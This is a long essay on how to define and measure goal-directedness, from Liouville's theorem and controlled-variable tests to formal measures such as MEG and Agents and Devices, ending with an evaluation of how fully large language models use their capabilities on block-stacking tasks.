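The last row follows from the recurrence theorem, under which a system like this one eventually comes back close to almost any state it has been in. The textbook section *3.8 Liouville's Theorem* gives the example of a gas whose atoms repeatedly all gather in one corner of a room. Nobody will see such a return, because the chance of finding all 10,000 molecules on the left at a random moment is about one in 10³⁰¹⁰. *Defining optimization* still accepts the implication that optimisation can only be temporary in systems whose trajectories eventually spread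 over the whole space of states.

The same force can count as a cause of convergence or as a perturbation, depending on where we draw the system's boundary. One reader of Flint's essay gave the example of a satellite with engines that correct its orbit. Air resistance slows the satellite, and without the engines it would end up as wreckage on the ground. If the target is the wreckage, air resistance drives the system towards it and the engines are a perturbation. If the target is the chosen orbit, the engines are part of the system and air resistance is the perturbation.

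### Why a closed classical system cannot converge

The strongest argument that convergence depends on the choice of variables comes from classical mechanics. The complete state of a classical system is the position and momentum of every particle in each direction. For the gas, that is 60,000 numbers, which we can treat as a single point in a 60,000-dimensional space called phase space. A set of possible starting states is a region of phase space with a volume.

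Liouville's theorem, as MathWorld's *Liouville's Phase Space Theorem* states it, is that the motion preserves this volume. If B is a region of starting states and φₜ(B) is the region those states occupy after a time t, then

volume of φₜ(B) = volume of B

The theorem covers Hamiltonian systems, whose motion follows from a single function H, usually the total energy. Each position q changes at the rate ∂H/∂p, and the matching momentum p changes at the rate −∂H/∂q. The rate at which a region expands is the sum, over all such pairs, of

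∂/∂q (∂H/∂p) − ∂/∂p (∂H/∂q)

Each term is zero, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. A region can therefore change shape but not volume.

The lecture notes *11. Introduction to Liouville's Theorem* illustrate this with falling bodies whose starting positions and momenta fill a square in phase space. Gravity adds the same momentum to every body, and the bodies that started with more momentum travel further. The square therefore slants into a parallelogram with the same area. No point enters or leaves the region, because paths in phase space never cross.

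Suppose that a closed system has a basin B and a smaller target set T, and every state in B has reached T by some time t. The region φₜ(B) then fits inside T, so its volume is no greater than T's. But it also has the same volume as B, so B cannot be larger than T.

The limit on volume still holds if the states arrive at different times. The starting states that have settled in T for good by time t all lie inside T at that moment, so together they take up no more volume than T does. As t increases, this group grows to include every state that will ever settle, and the limit on its volume stays the same. *3.8 Liouville's Theorem* uses recurrence to reach the same conclusion, that a Hamiltonian system with a bounded phase space has no attractors.

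This is a serious problem for Flint, who applies the definition to physically closed systems and insists on describing them physically. For example, the states of a computer running a search are the configurations of its atoms. If those states include the atoms' momenta, classical mechanics rules out a target set smaller than its basin.

In a description that leaves out heat, a marble released in a bowl settles at the bottom from many different starting states. Suppose friction halves the region of position and momentum that the marble could occupy every second. After ten seconds, this region is 1,024 times smaller. The total volume of possible states for the marble, bowl and air together has not changed, so the region that the molecules of the bowl and air could occupy must have grown by a factor of at least 1,024. Marbles released from different points come to rest in the same place, but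 each warms the bowl in a slightly different way. If someone could reverse the velocity of every molecule, each marble would climb back to where it started.

A system that passes heat to its surroundings can shrink its own region of phase space, so the argument from Liouville's theorem does not apply to open systems. One of Flint's suggested refinements, an outside power supply, opens the system in this way if the waste heat can also leave. The other, a time limit, does not help, because the theorem holds at every moment.

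### Whether the universe optimises for disorder

Flint excludes the universe's drift towards maximum disorder because nearly all arrangements of matter are already close to it. The gas in the box is a small version of the same case. Its target is too large to qualify if we count arrangements, but small enough if we count the possible numbers of molecules on the left.

Some of Flint's readers thought the universe should qualify. One saw no value in the size condition and said that a system is a strong optimiser if it brings nearly everything in its basin into the target. Another compared the universe to a metal bar that is hot at one end. The bar's temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution, and uniform temperature is a very small part of the possible distributions. This reader preferred to count large-scale states, such as temperatures, because people care about them and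 rarely care about exact arrangements of atoms.

Another reader challenged the case for exclusion with the example of a closed box of dirt, air and fungal spores. When a mushroom grows, the disorder in the box increases, so the atoms can be arranged in more ways as a grown mushroom with its waste and heat than as the original dirt. If we count arrangements, the mushroom fails for the same reason as the universe.

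I think this objection succeeds, and Liouville's theorem extends it to the sealed tree and the sealed builders. Their target sets are also no smaller than their basins when we count microscopic states. Flint cannot use this count to exclude the universe and then use a coarser one to include the tree. A consistent definition can still count the marble, the tree and the universe as optimising systems relative to stated large-scale variables, but we would then need another way to explain what is special about the tree.

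Coarse variables create another problem. Suppose we add ten switches to the box of gas, each with a spring that returns it to "off". The basin now contains 1,024 times as many states but the target set is no larger, so the box appears to be a far more powerful optimiser. A reader who raised this problem suggested using the simplest description of the system, but suspected that the result would still depend on the observer's assumptions. The reader hoped for a theorem showing that two observers' measurements could differ by at most a constant, but doubted that one existed.

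### Harmless and damaging dependence

Measurements generally depend on a choice of variables, and this is usually harmless. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second, the passenger's speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone can convert one into the other. Similarly, "an hour after someone removes the partition, the number of molecules on the left will be between 4,700 and 5,300" is true or false whoever is asking, because the claim includes the choices it depends on.

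The dependence on an observer's choices becomes a problem when someone leaves those choices out and says that the box has the goal of spreading its molecules evenly. An observer who tracks the count sees convergence, while one who tracks every molecule does not. Both describe the box's behaviour correctly, so watching it for longer cannot settle which of them has identified its goal. If the only reason to prefer one description is the observer's interests, the box's goal depends on those interests too.

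Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a mouse in a grid with a black hole. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it moves, so wandering at random gets it there just as surely as trying to. They argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model its choices and their effect on the outcome.

A more general problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An experimenter can rule out some of these possibilities, for example by swapping in another piece of cheese and seeing whether the mouse still runs to it. But the description of a goal can always include a further condition, so more than one description will fit the results of any finite set of experiments.

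Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. But how well a stated model fits a system is objective. Their argument therefore weakens the idea that a system has a single correct goal much more than it weakens claims that specify the model.

### Disturbing a candidate variable

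The psychologist William Powers proposed the test for the controlled variable, which uses a system's own behaviour to identify what it controls. The experimenter guesses a variable, works out how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the change, then applies the disturbance and measures the actual change. Suppose opening a window should cool a room by 8 degrees, but the temperature falls by only half a degree because the heating comes on. This is evidence that the heating system controls the temperature. The experimenter repeats the test with other disturbances and checks that control fails when the system can no longer sense the variable. This last check excludes the marble, which returns to the bottom of its bowl without sensing anything.

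Okasha discusses a similar experiment, which the philosopher Larry Wright described in 1973. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. According to Wright, the amount of oxygen around them normally varies with the sunlight, so they could be keeping either one constant. An experimenter with artificial lamps can vary the light alone. The plankton respond by moving to where the light is as bright as before, and Wright concluded that constant light is the goal of the behaviour and constant oxygen its function. Okasha thinks the plankton are more likely to benefit by avoiding predators, but accepts that a behaviour's goal and its function can differ in this way.

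This is progress, because an observer who cares only about oxygen will get the same result. But the experimenter still has to think of light as a candidate and find a way to separate it from everything that normally varies with it. The test cannot distinguish the brightness of the light from its logarithm, since anything that holds one constant also holds the other constant. The experimenter also has to decide which disturbances the system must oppose, and how strongly.

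A further difficulty is that a behaviour's effects can form a causal chain. When plankton keep the light constant, they also keep the activity of their light receptors constant. Okasha suggests that choosing one effect in such a chain as "the" goal is partly a matter of convention. An experimenter could make the choice less dependent on convention by breaking the link between the light and the receptors and testing whether the behaviour still adapts.

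### Agents as systems that would change their policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal procedure. It defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

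Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, compared with 0.70 if it chooses right. These figures swap if the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and a mouse with time to learn this will start going left. They also swap if the experimenter keeps the original odds for the cheese but makes the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four.

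The mouse therefore adapts to both the ice and the position of the cheese. To find out which of its effects the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the causal link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use such tests to label variables as decisions, as utilities (the outcomes that decisions aim at), or as neither.

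The procedure provably gives the correct labels under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds to each change by choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. Another is that the experimenter can impose any fixed relationship between a variable and its causes, and that the agents can take it into account. No laboratory could do all this with a real mouse. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

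Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, are not agents once training stops, although the training process is one. I think this dependence is harmless, because the thermostat and the thermostat with its designers are two different systems.

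The choice of variables is harder to dismiss. If the model leaves out the cheese but includes the mouse's position, the procedure labels the position as the utility. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the frame, meaning the choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also points out that the procedure finds an agent when the model includes variables representing the mouse's policy, the ice and the odds for the cheese, but finds none when the model omits them, although the two causal models are essentially the same.

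Observers can often correct a model that omits a variable. If one thinks the mouse aims at a position and another thinks it aims at cheese, they can put both variables into one model and cut the link between them. But some disagreements would remain. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed description of the system contains two agents, since the actor aims at a high score from the critic and the critic aims at accurate predictions. A coarser description contains one agent, which aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. They advise including aspects of the environment "that we are concerned with", so the choice of variables still depends on the observer's interests.

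### Variables that do not come from the observer

Another proposal is that some variables are natural to almost any observer. The AI researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in a system makes no difference to anything far away, and a short summary contains nearly everything that does. For example, after the molecules in a box have collided a few times, their number, their total energy and the size of the box are enough to predict most of what anyone could later measure. Very different minds might therefore settle on the same summary.

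If the hypothesis is correct, it would explain why people can agree about temperatures and trees even when their interests differ. But it assumes that observers have roughly similar access to the world. Dennett's Martians, who can follow every particle, would not need the summary. People may also agree because, as one reader of Flint's essay pointed out, they build systems around their own categories, and later observers learn the categories from those systems. Natural variables also would not distinguish goals from other endpoints, because temperature is as natural as any variable, and the gas reaches an even temperature without having that as a goal.

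*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) puts the coarse description inside the agent. In this model, the agent's own coarse-grained dynamics partly initiate an action, so an external trigger is not the only cause. But the paper acknowledges that it is not yet clear how the system would determine "meaningful" goals internally.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the standard in the way living things maintain themselves. The rest of the body depends on the heart to pump blood at a certain rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly is failing whether or not anybody is watching. They extend the idea to behaviour, where habits depend on one another much as organs do. In this account, goals are temporary attractors within the network of habits. A goal-directed action must begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances, and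 end appropriately, which can include giving up coherently.

This gives a reason to prefer some variables over others, but we still have to say what is maintaining itself. A single habit strengthens itself each time someone acts on it, yet Barandiaran and Rama say that it resembles a parasite more than a subject, and they require a complex web of habits. Okasha describes a real parasite, a liver fluke that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs this to complete its life cycle, so whether the climb counts as a success depends on whether we judge it by the ant's survival or the fluke's. The account is also of little help with a chess program, which does nothing to maintain itself.

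### Frames and projections

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that no such proposal could remove the observer's choices. They take agency to require a boundary, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to pursue the goal. Each requirement depends on a prior commitment, and they call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

An observer could count a stick as part of the person using it or leave it out. Whether an action originates inside the system depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues found. An observer can also describe almost any system as pursuing some goal, even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output, so calling a goal meaningful requires an additional principle. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A fixed policy looks adaptive if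 giving different outputs for different inputs is enough, but not if its output for the same input has to change.

The argument makes a convincing case for stating the frame, but a weaker one for Abel and colleagues' further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Two plausible frames that give different answers about a thermostat may still give the same answer about a person, and needing a principle for choosing a frame does not make all principles equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would make Dennett's intentional stance one such principle. They offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Physics has a definition and a rule for converting measurements between frames, and this rule makes the dependence of speed on a frame harmless.

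Okasha considers the more radical view that people project goals onto nature. Biologists do not generally use "goal-directed" as a technical term, and the processes that philosophers call goal-directed have little in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that, from an early age, people see purpose where there is none. Our reaction to these processes may therefore be what unites them. Each looks like something a creature with a conscious aim would do or design.

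Okasha's example of *Portia* spiders makes it clearer what people project. These spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they appear to study the route before setting out. Experiments found no planning. At each moment, the spider chooses its direction by a simple rule based on whether it sees horizontal lines. Observers who credited the spider with a plan were wrong about the mechanism but right that it gets around obstacles to its prey.

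Projectivism is therefore more plausible for claims about inner purposes than for claims about convergence, since a tadpole becomes a frog whatever anyone feels about it. The variety of the examples is also no objection to a purely behavioural concept, because things can share a property for different reasons, as soap bubbles and planets do in being round. But we cannot infer what is inside tadpoles, salmon and thermostats from the fact that they are all goal-directed in this sense, just as we cannot infer what made something round from the fact that it is round.

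## Measuring goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Every policy maximises some utility function, meaning a rule that gives each outcome a number. Suppose a mouse in a maze turns left, left, right and left for no reason. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of turns and 0 to every other sequence makes the mouse a perfect maximiser. Dennett's lectern is also a maximiser if we give a high number to its staying where it is. An even simpler utility function gives every outcome the same number, which makes anything the mouse does optimal.

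We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that some goal fits its behaviour. A useful measure has to exclude some candidate goals or give some less weight. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions both options. An observer can consider only goals that do not refer to the system's own actions, or can penalise complicated utility functions. Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal should shorten the description of events was an informal version of this penalty.

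### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a direct rule from what it has observed and done so far to what it does next. They describe an agent by a utility function, and assume that it usually chooses the best action for that function. Each hypothesis gives the observed behaviour a probability. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

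P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Both hypotheses cover many particular goals or rules, so each probability on the right is a weighted average. The weights address the triviality problem because a simplicity prior gives a description that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. A goal that lists every turn the mouse makes needs about as many bits as the list, so its lower weight offsets its greater accuracy. "Get the cheese" stays the same length however far the mouse runs, so its weight doesn't fall.

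A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". Orseau and colleagues' third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A direct description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numerical weights, but the goal of winning at Go takes a few words. The network therefore looks like an agent on this test, even though it can choose strong moves by reacting only to the current position, without searching ahead, so being classed as an agent doesn't imply that a system plans.

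Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis had four goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis covered rules that depend only on the triangle's last move and what is in the next cell, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each route, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

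| Route | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight route, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For the random route, the probability of a device was 0.92, although neither hypothesis explains that route well. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the method cannot reject both hypotheses. The wall-following result does not test whether the triangle wants to avoid walls, because that was not one of the four goals.

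For another route, the result depends heavily on the observer's prior. The triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. If the observer assumes that an agent never changes its goal, the figures are 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent, or odds of about a trillion to one in favour of a device. If the prior allows occasional changes of goal, the agent's figure for the same route falls to 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

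Using the most general simplicity prior does not remove this dependence. If devices can be any computer program, a device can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal. Its description is longer than the agent's only by the planner's fixed length, so the agent hypothesis can never be favoured by more than that number of bits. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises a program's running time. Devices are then penalised for the time they spend planning, but agents are defined as planning without this penalty, so nearly everything might start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by changing the weight of a goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, but the observed behaviour does not determine how large this correction should be. Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

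### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses random choice, rather than a device, as the alternative to a goal. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by treating all its options as equally likely.

This requires a prediction of what a system with that utility function would do. Predicting perfect choices would not work, because a single mistake would refute the hypothesis. The method therefore considers every average level of utility that the system could achieve. For each level, it takes the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. The score uses whichever of these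 policies predicts the real one best:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π′ is one of the maximally random policies for the utility function U. The sum covers every decision D, n_D is the number of options in D, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

The simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and chooses which way to go. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a given success rate q, the most random policy is to go towards the cheese with probability q, whichever side it is on. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, the average log probability of its choices under this prediction is

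p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q equals p. Guessing at random gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so the score is

MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average log probability | MEG, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A single two-way choice can provide at most one bit, or 0.69 nats. Scores add up over decisions, so a mouse that chose correctly in ten out of ten such decisions would score 6.9. MEG is therefore an amount of evidence and cannot be read as a percentage.

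A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements perfectly and the measure ignores whether it runs toward the cheese or away from it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, if we want to distinguish the two cases.

Doubling every number in a utility function changes neither the preferences it describes nor MEG. In this respect MEG improves on simply inserting the utility function into the formula used in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour. Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, that formula gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.13. If the values are +2 and −2, the figure rises to −0.018, although the mouse's behaviour and preferences are the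 same.

When the goal is unknown, the observer can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. This brings back the triviality problem if the class includes every function of the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. Choosing target variables that exclude the actions avoids this problem. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions, in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

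The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the traveller towards it. An optimal policy for reaching the goal scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 16.8 when it covered three squares, and 18.9 when it covered four. Many policies can reach an easy goal, so reaching one is weaker evidence that the system is aiming at it.

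A neural network then searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy. It found functions scoring between 32 and 35 for every size of goal. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so for the larger goals, a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the one for which it was optimal. A high score shows that a goal is useful for prediction, but not necessarily that it is the designer's goal.

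MEG also tends not to separate ends from means. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a system's actions today can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. This is useful when an observer cannot wait to see the later state, but it means a high score for an outcome does not show that the system values that outcome for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues' experiment of cutting the link between the mouse's position and the cheese does address that question.

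### Consistent beliefs and optimal actions

Besides testing predictions, we can ask whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs that change rationally and lead to the best actions, as Biehl and Virgo (2022) do in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent seeks reward but sees only indirect signs of the state of its world.

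Biehl and Virgo start with a machine that has inputs, internal states and outputs, where each output depends only on the current internal state. An interpretation pairs each internal state with a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden states of some imagined world. It must meet two conditions. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives. And each output must be the best action for the current belief.

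They illustrate this with a problem Edward Sondik published in 1978, in which the world has two hidden states. The machine stores a single number m between 0 and 1, which we interpret as its probability that the world is in state 1. It gives output 1 if m is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise.

Suppose m is 0, so that the machine is certain the world is in state 2. It gives output 1. In Sondik's problem, this action leaves the world equally likely to be in either state. Input 1 then arrives with probability 1/5 if the world is in state 1, and 3/5 if it is in state 2. After input 1, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of

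(½ × ⅕) / (½ × ⅕ + ½ × ⅗) = ¼

The machine also gets ¼, but by applying a fixed rule for changing m, in this case 15/(6m + 20) − ½, rather than by calculating in these terms. Since ¼ is above 0.1188, its next output is 2, the best action for that belief.

The rewards in the problem exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. Its beliefs can also be false. The imagined world may be nothing like the machine's real surroundings, as long as the machine's beliefs and actions are consistent with one another. This separates having a goal from achieving it, which is useful for cases such as Okasha's salmon swimming towards a dried-up stream. But the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the definition excludes systems that only approximate it, as any real animal would.

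Biehl and Virgo's conditions concern internal states, which makes their test more demanding than one based on behaviour alone. But the triviality problem remains. Any machine whose current state and input completely determine its next state can be interpreted as solving a decision problem in which the hidden state of the world is a copy of the machine's own state, inputs arrive at random, and whatever output the machine gives in each state is rewarded. Under this interpretation, the machine is always certain of the hidden state, always right about it, and always acting optimally. We learn something about a system from a consistent interpretation only if we have an independent reason to use that decision problem.

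### A formal version of the intentional stance

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which goals and beliefs we can attribute to a policy without considering internal states. They combine the goals and beliefs into what they call a teleo-environment, an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and also produces a success signal the system cannot see. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if it gives the highest possible chance of at least one success. If a system's policy is optimal, we can consistently treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and trying to succeed there.

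They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible, so that policy is the only optimal one. A policy that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, so are the policies in it, so the mixture cannot be the only optimal policy.

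McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone hoping to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), applies the challenge to Agents and Devices. The theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate agents from non-agents when every goal and every imagined environment is allowed, so a prior is needed. A comparison with a stated prior may still be useful, because the environment that punishes every departure would usually take a very long description.

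The framework also leads to an unexpected rule for updating beliefs. Suppose a system's first step succeeds nine times out of ten. Success leads to room X, and failure leads to room Y, which looks the same. In X, action A brings a second success, and in Y, action B brings a first one. An observer would say the system is probably in X. But a system that needs only one success should act as if it were in Y and choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, while choosing A leaves the chance at 90%.

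The system therefore acts as if it were certain that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", because when we attribute a belief at each step, we have to assume that success has not yet happened. We can always choose another teleo-environment, in which success can happen only once, so that the beliefs follow the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. Both interpretations fit the same policy, so an observer who knows only what a system does cannot always work out its beliefs separately from its goal.

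McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which permissible attributions are better or more natural. Their account therefore omits the central part of Dennett's, in which the stance has to be more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and computation, and they have shown that such limits change the results. For example, a driver who cannot remember which exits have gone by can do best by choosing at random.

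The four approaches ask different questions and rely on different information.

| Approach | Question | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Does a goal or a direct rule explain the behaviour better? | The system's boundary, a model of its environment, the candidate goals and rules, and their prior weights |
| *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | How much better than chance does a goal predict the decisions? | Which variables are decisions and targets, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment |
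| Biehl and Virgo | Do the internal states behave like rational beliefs? | The system's boundary and its complete internal dynamics |
| McGregor and colleagues | For which goals and environments is the policy optimal? | The complete policy, including responses to inputs that the system may never receive |

### Whether any such measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard direct most of their criticism at MEG, and several of their examples are variations on its mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes every system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. In another example, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse, and its behaviour is also trivially optimal.

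*Measuring Goal-Directedness* contains a theorem that deals with these examples. If a system's decisions cannot affect the value of a utility function, its MEG for that function is zero. All policies then achieve the same utility, and the most random one chooses every option equally often, so the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. The stone scores zero for a simpler reason, because it has only one option and therefore no choices to predict.

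Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may handle the example of the stone. But they object that zero is also the highest score available in the empty maze, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. This is true, but the score they share is the lowest on the scale. A better objection would be that a mouse could search an empty maze purposefully and still score zero. MEG measures the evidence available in a particular setting, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence of whether the mouse is looking for cheese, so testing for that goal requires a maze with cheese in it.

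Rajcic and Søgaard say that the black hole that catches the mouse whichever way it goes is a harder case, because the mouse's choices do lead to different intermediate states. Whether they "affect" the outcome might depend on how we draw the model. If the utility function depends only on falling into the hole, the score is zero in either model, because the mouse's choices don't change its utility. The score can rise above zero if we add another target, such as which side the mouse falls in from, but that is a different goal, so it can have a different score.

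These replies do not solve the problem of how finely to describe a goal. CliffWorld shows that MEG can distinguish a broad goal from a narrower one when they lead to different predictions. But "eat this cheese" and "eat any cheese" get the same score in a maze that only ever contains one piece.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice can each smell the cheese and observe the other's decision as they both move. Each decision depends on the other, so the diagram of causes contains a loop, which MEG's causal models do not allow. If the mice are competing, one may also bluff by moving away from the cheese. To interpret that move, the other has to consider what the first expects it to think. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

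Part of this difficulty comes from how the example is set up. Two mice that move at the same instant cannot both react to the other's move, so dividing the chase into short steps removes the loop. An observer can then score one mouse by treating the other's actual policy as part of the environment. The result applies only to that opponent, and it may take a lot of computation when there are many agents. These practical limits are serious, but they do not make the measure less objective.

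The case against objectivity is strongest where the observer has to choose the target variables. Rajcic and Søgaard would still accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They themselves propose placing AI systems in realistic simulations and observing what patterns of behaviour emerge, without trying to define the goals. This is partly because, after an experiment with probing classifiers, they also doubt that anyone can read goals from a network's internal states. Simulation would reveal some kinds of harmful behaviour directly, but it also depends on the observer's choices, because whoever runs it has to decide what to record and which behaviour counts as persistent.

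### Separating goal-directedness from capability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may have an excellent one and not care much about cheese. If the model includes the position of the cheese but not what the mouse can smell, its MEG is 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities:

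GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same capabilities − random performance)

Performance here means the average result over many attempts. If the mouse can smell the cheese perfectly, it could succeed every time, so its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time, the best it can do is 0.8, so it scores 1. The triviality problem does not arise, because the experimenters state the goal in advance and tell the system what it is.

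The difficult part is working out what a system could have done. To do this, Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into smaller ones, and tested each language model on the parts separately. The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

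In the information-gathering task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate test, it only had to estimate one block's height. Everitt and colleagues added randomly chosen errors from this test to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and recorded the real height of that tower. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the tower task as in the separate test. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks gave the baseline.

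Three other tasks followed the same plan. In the first, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while random actions replaced 20% of its own and 20% of the updates contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The third combined all these demands with unknown heights. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each task.

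Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall a little short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

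The scores differed from plain performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built about as well in the full task as when building was their only job. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when tested on building alone but did no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower.

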